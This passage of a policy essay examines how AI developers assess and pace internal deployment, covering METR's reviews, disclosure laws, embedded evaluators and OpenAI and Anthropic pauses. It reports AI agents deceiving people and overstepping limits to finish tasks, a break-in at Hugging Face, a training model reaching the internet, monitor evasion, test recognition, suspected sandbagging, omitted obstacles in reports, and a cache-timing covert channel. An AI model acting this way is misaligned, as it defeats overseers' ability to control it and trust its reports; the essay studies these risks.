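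METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts. Where progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR reports mixed evidence on motive. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. In assessing motive, it relied mostly on real incidents and gave little weight to tests of models' inclinations. As for opportunity, METR thought that monitoring the agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks. The companies' monitoring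 had caught many real cases, though its quality varied.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

According to this finding, the agents of March could do only limited damage, whether or not they were aligned. That makes it easier to establish, but it holds only while the agents remain poor at stealth and strategy. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The first unauthorised message between OpenAI's agents, which preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, was sent on 12 May. That was eight weeks after METR's assessment window closed and a week before METR published.

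#### The terms METR accepted

The four companies had no right to approve the joint report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could redact private information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the private information about itself, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is.

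METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader commented under the summary: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

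METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to take them seriously. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report on all four companies seems to have appeared by early December. By then, METR had published narrower work on OpenAI's monitoring and on Anthropic's research.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own reports

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible, and that the same assessment would hold for future models within a specified scope. Such an argument could produce a positive lead time because it is finished before the next model exists. But someone still has to check that the new model falls within the scope, and that check is hardest when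 there has been a large jump in ability.

The quickest review covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026. METR (2026) published the review on 12 March. Anthropic had sent a revised report on 3 March, which METR also reviewed, so outside criticism can apparently improve a company's document within weeks. But the review came out 35 days after Opus 4.6 launched and 16 days after Claude Mythos Preview entered widespread internal use.

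The next review was more critical. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. But METR published the review on 8 May, when Anthropic's staff had already been using a stronger model for 73 days. If the criticism had been a good reason to keep Opus 4.6 away from research, it would have come too late.

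#### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes it as 186 pages covering February to July. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research "low", with noticeably less confidence than before. It also raised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk, after disclosing that a classifier meant to block dangerous requests had a gap for eleven months. A company's written assessment can therefore be wrong for most of a year because of a fault the company hasn't noticed.

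The report covered Model 2, which Anthropic had not released (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Model 2 finished training in July, so this assessment came between two and six and a half weeks later. A rule requiring reports only at release would have produced no report on Model 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its misalignment argument as a series of numbered claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", a serious, undiscovered fault that affects the model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely. The report cites four lines of evidence for this claim. Experience with earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment each suggest that the fault is unlikely. Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to produce bad models and its knowledge of how it trained the models being assessed each suggest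 that the fault is "somewhat unlikely".

No single line of evidence is as strong as the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on combining them. If, to use invented figures, each of the four lines cuts the odds of a hidden fault by a factor of three and all are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if the record of earlier models comes from the same kind of audit as the new assessment, and a fault that evades one also evades the other, those two lines count as one and the factor is 27. Anthropic lists two related limitations: capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

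The argument also depends on the fault being improbable, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophe if the fault existed. The same evidence would be much less reassuring to a sceptic who starts out thinking hidden misalignment is more likely.

The August report also has a section on the review process before internal deployment. This suggests that Anthropic has kept some form of the check it introduced with Mythos Preview.

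#### METR's two verdicts on it

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the result as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

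The second review, on automated research, followed on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had denied in its August report. This review drew on METR's longer investigation of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, so it used far more private data.

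The two reviews show how access and openness can conflict. Jurkovic and colleagues had no private data beyond the report itself, and Anthropic removed nothing. The longer investigation drew on far more data, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Neither review is decisive for someone who doesn't already trust METR, because the first has little evidence behind it and the evidence for the second is mostly secret.

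### The early-warning threshold

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Crossing that threshold is supposed to mean that these precautions are due, not that a catastrophe is likely. METR's two findings about the July models are therefore compatible.

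According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's position in August was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The policy uses a different baseline. Its threshold is "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

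Whether Anthropic has reached the twofold threshold can depend on which pace is used as the baseline. On METR's central estimates for October, Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace and would have been moving at 1.2 times that pace without AI. It therefore reached the threshold relative to its old pace, but fell short relative to the pace it would have had without AI, at 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast.

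After METR published, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's announcement to investors on 10 November came 118 days late. METR judged the catastrophic risk in that period to be low, so the delay probably did little harm. But the threshold is meant to give early warning, and it can't do that reliably if it takes an eleven-week investigation to find out whether a company has crossed it.

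### How late the verdicts arrive

The table gives the lag for each of the 2026 assessments. The last column shows how many new models a company would finish during the lag at a rate of one every 30 days, roughly the interval between Anthropic's Model 3 and Model 4.

| METR's assessment | Counting from | Published | Lag | New models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Date of the report, 11 February | 12 March | 29 days (4 weeks) | About 1 |
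| February report, automated research | End of February | 8 May | 69 days (10 weeks) | About 2 |
| Frontier Risk Report | End of the window, 16 March | 19 May | 64 days (9 weeks) | About 2 |
| August report, misalignment | 15 July | 20 October | 97 days (14 weeks) | About 3 |
| August report, automated research | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days (16 weeks) | Nearly 4 |

Thirty days is a short interval even for Anthropic, which finished two models after Model 2 between 15 July and 5 November. The starting points also differ, and all of them favor the evaluators, since staff may already have been using the models for some time. Even so, METR published each of these verdicts after the internal use it covered had begun.

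The waiting periods Amodei proposes would end before a review that took 113 days. A company that waited 90 days, the top of his range, would begin capability research 23 days before the review ended. With Anthropic's present wait of 14 days, the research would begin 99 days before the review ended.

The cause of the delay varies. For the November review, 28 days passed between 15 July and the start of METR's investigation, which took another 78. METR published a week after the investigation ended, so faster publication would have saved at most a week. For the Frontier Risk Report, most of the delay came after the assessment. The assessment window lasted 28 days, and another 64 passed before publication, including a week's notice to the companies. Analysis and writing must have taken part of that time, but agreeing with four companies on what to disclose can't have been quick.

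The table measures the lag for the public. A developer may learn an evaluator's view sooner and can act on a private warning, so its own lag may be shorter.

### What the law requires

Most outside assessment is voluntary. The main rules on internal use concern what a company has to write about itself.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | A published approach to catastrophic risk from internal use; a review of safeguards when deciding on extensive internal use; private reports to the state, normally every three months |
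| New York, RAISE Act | From 2027 | Nearly the same text on internal use; the state's financial regulator may add rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Outside audits of whether a company follows its own safety plan |
| EU Code of Practice | Dates from 2025 | A report on each model, including how the company has used it and expects to use it in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models |

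The California and New York provisions come closer to requiring evidence before internal use than one might expect. Transformer quotes nearly identical wording from both states, under which a developer must review the adequacy of its safeguards "as part of the decision" to use a frontier model extensively inside the company. This implies that the review should happen before that use begins.

But the laws don't specify which tests that review must include, how long the tests must run, or what result should stop the company from proceeding. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that these laws set no minimum standard of quality for a company's safety practices. A developer that looked over its safeguards for a day and found them adequate could probably comply. The rule also covers only "extensive" internal use, which may not include a test or a small pilot.

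Periodic reports don't set a useful deadline either. If a company files every three months, a model it starts using the day after a filing can do research for nearly three months before the next one. If the company starts using a new model every 30 days, three could begin work between filings. In California the reports go to a state emergency office, where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed this and the legislature removed the provision. If a report contained something alarming, the adviser could alert the attorney general, but under the current law even the governor couldn't force the company to act.

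The European Code is more specific about AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement to describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in the development of other models. The words "has been used" allow for the possibility that a company used the model before writing the report. The paper also points out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which details of internal use a company should disclose.

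Illinois will use outside auditors, but only to check whether a company is following its own plan. An auditor could find perfect compliance with a plan that requires very little. thezvi reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company has written a second document, a "frontier compliance framework", that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei disputed parts of Calvin's list. If Calvin is right on this point, an audit against that document would test little about the company's internal use.

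So none of these rules sets a standard of evidence that a model must meet before a company uses it for its own research.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, as part of its call to slow frontier AI development, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside the company for an independent body and have continuing access to its systems and staff. Kaplan's support in December for auditors based inside AI companies suggests that Anthropic still wants this.

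Anthropic's commitment on independent evaluators has produced little output to judge so far. Jurkovic and colleagues began their October review before the commitment was announced and did not have the access it describes, but they expect different terms in future. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish says that METR's November work was also separate from the commitment. The published METR reviews of autumn 2026 therefore show what evaluators could do under the old arrangements.

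David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its monitoring and security for AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. It was quick compared with METR's other work, probably because the question was narrow and Rein could test the systems directly.

An embedded evaluator would save time mainly at the start. In the November review, it could have begun work by 15 July and saved the first 28 days. With standing access, it might also have spent less of the next 78 days finding out what data existed and what they meant. But much of the work would remain. Long tasks would still take a long time to observe, and the evaluator would have no better way than the researchers to tell a well-hidden fault from good behaviour.

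Embedding outside assessors in a company may be more useful for catching incidents than for judging models. Before the Hugging Face break-in, someone whose job was to ask questions across teams might have told OpenAI's incident leaders what other staff already knew about the agents' messages. That person would also have needed a way to get the test stopped.

Independence is harder to protect when an evaluator works inside the company. METR softened its conduct to preserve relationships even with companies that it visited only for a project. An evaluator who depends on the company for daily access has more to lose by annoying it, and under a voluntary commitment the company can end the arrangement. The terms of access matter at least as much as being on site: whether the evaluator can publish without approval, whether the company must explain publicly if it ends the access, and whether the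 evaluator's opinion is due before the company starts using a new model.

An evaluator may be able to publish a short verdict on the day of internal deployment, stating whether it had seen the evidence and whether it thought the use was acceptably safe, and publish the details later. METR's freedom to publish its highest-level conclusions is a precedent, and a one-line verdict wouldn't show rivals how to go faster. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, and an evaluator with one day's notice would often have to say that it didn't know whether the use was safe.

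### Fuller disclosure about internal models

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes that companies write a risk report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). The report would argue why the model is safe to deploy, using a single format that would meet requirements in California, New York and the EU. It could generally concentrate on the most capable or most dangerous internal model, and information about threats from the company's own employees would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

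Requiring a developer to explain on day one why a model is safe removes the wait for the next quarterly filing, but it doesn't create the evidence. A developer that has tested the model for 24 hours must either delay or argue mostly from earlier models. A regulator who read the report would at least see which the developer had chosen.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what to disclose. They define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, so a company couldn't avoid the reporting by also releasing the model to customers. Their list covers what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards exist, and who governs their use. Some items are unusually concrete. A company would state whether its models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what proportion of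 changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tried to train or prompt a model to fool its monitors consistently. It would report a few benchmark scores at each major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

Publishing figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors, and news that a company is moving more of it to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Details of safeguards might help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. A company that admits to little human oversight also invites bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries, sometimes after a delay, and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality. They concede that this can't eliminate the harm to a company's reputation. Anthropic's redactions in November suggest another limit, since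 the company and the public may disagree about what a summary can safely include.

Most of this information takes little time to produce, because the company already has it or can count it. It can show when high-stakes use begins and how heavily the company relies on the model, though not whether the model is aligned. Outsiders learned in April 2026 that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview widely since 24 February. If a rule had required notice at internal deployment, they would have known on the first day and could have asked what evidence Anthropic had while the answer could still affect how it used the model.

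## Pauses and held-back releases

A developer that lacks evidence can wait for it, which raises *g* in the earlier notation. Waiting works even if the tests are slow, as long as the developer waits long enough and does not change the model in the meantime. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the August 2026 pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

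### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI had two reasons to stop in August. It had traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help.

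OpenAI described its measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its *Pacing our model development* says they were not a pause on all research, training or products. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August, it described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

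| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in; early results on Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and training; products | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest run | The same | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs and tests | At least 10 days, until 28 August |
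| Anthropic, summer | Apparently the break-ins during tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Training in other environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of the most capable models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Public release | Work on a successor | Permanent; successor released after 50 days |

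In the first four cases, the company paused only after a model had failed in a serious way. A pause that begins after such a failure can limit further use before better evidence arrives, but it can't make lead time positive for the use that has already happened.

The hold on OpenAI's largest run is a partial exception. The break-in prompted it, but OpenAI used smaller runs to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked before it started the largest one. That is the right order, although the results had to hold for a much larger run.

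OpenAI also restarted work selectively. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. Many Astra workloads had still not resumed on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, so safer training continues to require extra computing power after a pause ends.

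### The evidence that ended the September pause

The August measures were meant to prevent any single security failure from giving a model unauthorised internet access. On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced them, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. The incident did little damage, and OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to implement the new requirements. Still, a failure of the same kind so soon afterwards suggests that the two-week pause was too short to complete the repair.

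The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, ending the September pause. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so outsiders could not examine its reasons until training had been running again for three weeks.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. OpenAI had kept a few connections after July for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found flaws in almost every service that provided one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents also found a way to pass messages by altering data in a processor's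 cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI patched the flaws and now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages.

After this work, OpenAI reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence about containment but provides little evidence about alignment, since a well-contained model might still leave if it found a way out.

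The difference explains how 11 days could be enough. Testing whether a model can escape from a particular system is a narrow task, and agents can attack the system thousands of times in a week. It is much harder to establish whether the model would misuse an opportunity. OpenAI could therefore restart training before it had answered the harder question, by relying on stronger containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company depends more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain.

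However, internal use resumed the same day, and containment offers less protection in that setting. Employees can let a model use the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. A model that can edit code can plant a flaw in it without escaping containment.

OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In July the slow part was deciding to give the order, so the switch helps only if somebody recognises the danger. Engadget notes that OpenAI did not say what improvements would justify restoring internet access in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later decision to restore it meets any standard set in advance.

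### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2

The clearest case of a developer waiting because of evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided against releasing on 28 September. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. She described a trade-off between these behaviours and laziness, on which the model had improved. Training a model to persist through obstacles may also make it more likely to break rules that stand in its way.

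So the evidence came before public release, and OpenAI acted on it at some disadvantage to itself. But AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Jain distinguished between safety inside the company and the "extremely high bar" for shipping to users. A model that doesn't meet the bar for release may still be safe enough for internal use, and the announced decision was about release. A model that exceeds its authorisation could do at least as much damage inside a laboratory, where it may have access to the code that trains its successor.

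OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards, which gives reason to hope for clearly better results on the two faults that Jain described.

The published results are mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling did about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, and OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The new models may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, since they were compared with GPT-6 Astra, the version before it. Even so, matching GPT-6 Astra is not very reassuring, because the UK AI Security Institute had found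 that it carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

The evidence had also become harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that if tests become more misleading while scores stay level, developers are losing ground. If he is right that the tests are becoming more misleading, level scores could hide a decline, but they don't prove that there was one.

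Even the measurements of ability conflicted. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and deliberately underperformed on them. Differences between the tests could also explain the conflicting results.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that it had rated "High" for AI self-improvement. In response to the risks, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment of internal work. But it had already been using the model internally, so the assessment was published after the model's use in AI research had begun. The 50 days of extra work did much more to improve lead time for customers than for OpenAI.

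### Safety cases and staged reviews

On 28 September, the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

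This deadline is much better, because a training run can cause harm before the company has a finished model to test. It also makes the argument harder to write, because a safety case written on the first day of training must cover versions of the model that don't exist yet. Its writers can either argue that the containment will hold whatever the model becomes, or set limits on the model's behaviour and stop the run if it crosses them.

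OpenAI already tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also wants searches by auditing agents to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework for safety cases three days before it restarted training.

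In November OpenAI described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and required a safety review before a model advances from one to the next.

In the research stage, a model works in isolated environments. OpenAI tests whether the model behaves well and uses its strongest models to attack the barriers to test whether the isolation holds. During internal deployment, when the model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment, real-time monitoring and limits on what the model can do. It looks in particular for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data out.

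At each stage, reviewers must judge whether the protections together are enough for the model's abilities and access. A review before internal deployment is well timed for the risks of AI research. However, OpenAI describes the research stage as including the use of models as well as their training and testing, so models may begin some useful work before the second review.

The decision-makers are all part of OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its safety policy, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The November description says only that the advisory group and the committee "may" be involved in a determination. Outside evaluators can advise or criticise but have no vote in this process.

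The 2025 framework also requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. Models at the High level need safeguards only before deployment. GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, so the stricter rule applied to it. The rule would not have applied to a model that was High for self-improvement but not Critical in any category, even though that model's greatest danger might arise in research before release. The new staged reviews could close this gap if OpenAI applies them strictly.

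### The cost of waiting alone

A company that waits while its rivals continue can fall behind. Suppose, hypothetically, that two developers each take 30 days to finish a model, and one waits 14 days after each model before starting the next. In a year, it finishes about eight models and its rival finishes twelve. If both wait, both finish about eight. Real waits usually cause smaller delays because other research continues, but companies still have an incentive not to wait alone.

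In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mythos Preview entered widespread internal use the day Version 3.0 took effect.

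The new condition is understandable, since a careful company that drops out may leave frontier development to careless ones. But it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had nearly equal scores on Epoch AI's capability index in November. Two companies that close could each decide they lack the lead needed to pause, even if both would prefer to.

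The policy doesn't prevent voluntary pauses, and Anthropic has made some since. It paused training environments in the summer and later adopted the 14-day wait before capability research. But Anthropic chose these limited waits, whereas under the old pledge it promised to stop when safeguards were inadequate, even if the timing was inconvenient.

OpenAI describes the same pressure in an essay of 30 November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. It says the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This timing might have made a longer wait look expensive, but it doesn't show that either company cut a test short.

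### The case for pacing together

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that the companies slow down together. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic could take the first step alone and committed to it, but the other two need rivals and governments to agree.

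If every frontier developer waits the same number of days, each gains time for tests without falling behind the others. The proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei added in November, would put this into practice within the United States. But a shared wait doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the time well, and it can't produce evidence that nobody knows how to collect.

OpenAI's leaders largely agreed. Altman endorsed the call and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Pachocki had already asked for tools to coordinate pacing across labs and countries. He also said developers must be willing to "withhold further scaling" when they are not confident enough about safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

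By the end of November OpenAI was proposing shared capability thresholds. Developers would show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested basing the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. That is a sensible place to begin, though it would be a demanding test for OpenAI itself, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on evading monitors. The companies had not agreed on how to measure capability, and a few days later Kaplan objected to using pretraining loss.

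Others thought the danger was exaggerated. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that most frontier developers need, called warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives". He regards safety as an engineering problem. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, accepted that some caution was warranted but thought the warnings were turning into a panic, and he wanted the companies to manage the risks themselves. Trump called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, citing AI's economic benefits.

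Their most serious argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the pause produces evidence about American models while Chinese companies build the most advanced ones. This is a good reason to want an international agreement that countries can verify, but a weaker objection to a company waiting a few weeks when its lead is longer than that. Sacks prefers to leave safety to the companies, but the companies themselves report that competition puts any of them that stops alone at a disadvantage. With the president opposed, a binding wait in the United States looked unlikely in 2026, which left developers with voluntary ones.

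### Delaying release but not internal use

Some delays may make matters worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* (about June 2026) argues that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

The argument assumes that a company uses a model internally to build a more capable one, releases the new model, and then uses it internally to build the next. If a model eventually tries to take over, the catastrophe may happen after its release. But its goals will have come from the model that did the research, so the decisive mistake may have happened several steps before anyone considers holding the model back. A misaligned model that capable might also pass its tests, influence the decision about its release, or escape.

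When a company delays a release, the public, outside researchers and governments see older systems than the ones driving progress. They have less time to react to that progress and fewer advanced models to study, while the company accumulates abilities that nobody else has.

In the earlier 40-day example, with release on day 43, lead time was −39 days for research and +3 days for broad outside use. If the developer postpones release by 50 days, the time OpenAI took between shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2, lead time for outside use rises to +53 days but stays at −39 days for research. By the new release date, a developer that finishes a model every 30 days has three newer ones.

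AI Futures Notes would prefer the opposite order for any model close to automating AI research, with release first and research inside the company afterwards. In the example, starting research on day 43 would raise that lead time to +3 days as well. The author accepts that internal use helps a company assess alignment, but would rather new models start in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

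There are still good reasons to hold a model back. Release could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it gives rivals a better tool for their own research. The author thinks this help to rivals may be the largest drawback of release, and concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra gives another reason, which is that a model that doesn't stay within its authorisation could damage customers' systems, and customers would be less able than OpenAI to notice.

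A company can also reduce the secrecy without a full release by giving outside evaluators access to its internal models. AI Futures Notes includes a guess that limited access loses most of the benefits of release. That is probably true of public awareness, but the loss is smaller for alignment evidence, because a few skilled investigators with deep access can learn things that millions of customers can't, though customers are more likely to run into rare failures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo Research will get some unreleased models.

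The objection is therefore strongest against holds like those on Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, where the company postponed general release without announcing a matching limit on its own research. It doesn't apply to the September pause, which also stopped training and internal use, or to Anthropic's 14-day wait, which applies to capability research inside the company and doesn't change the release date.
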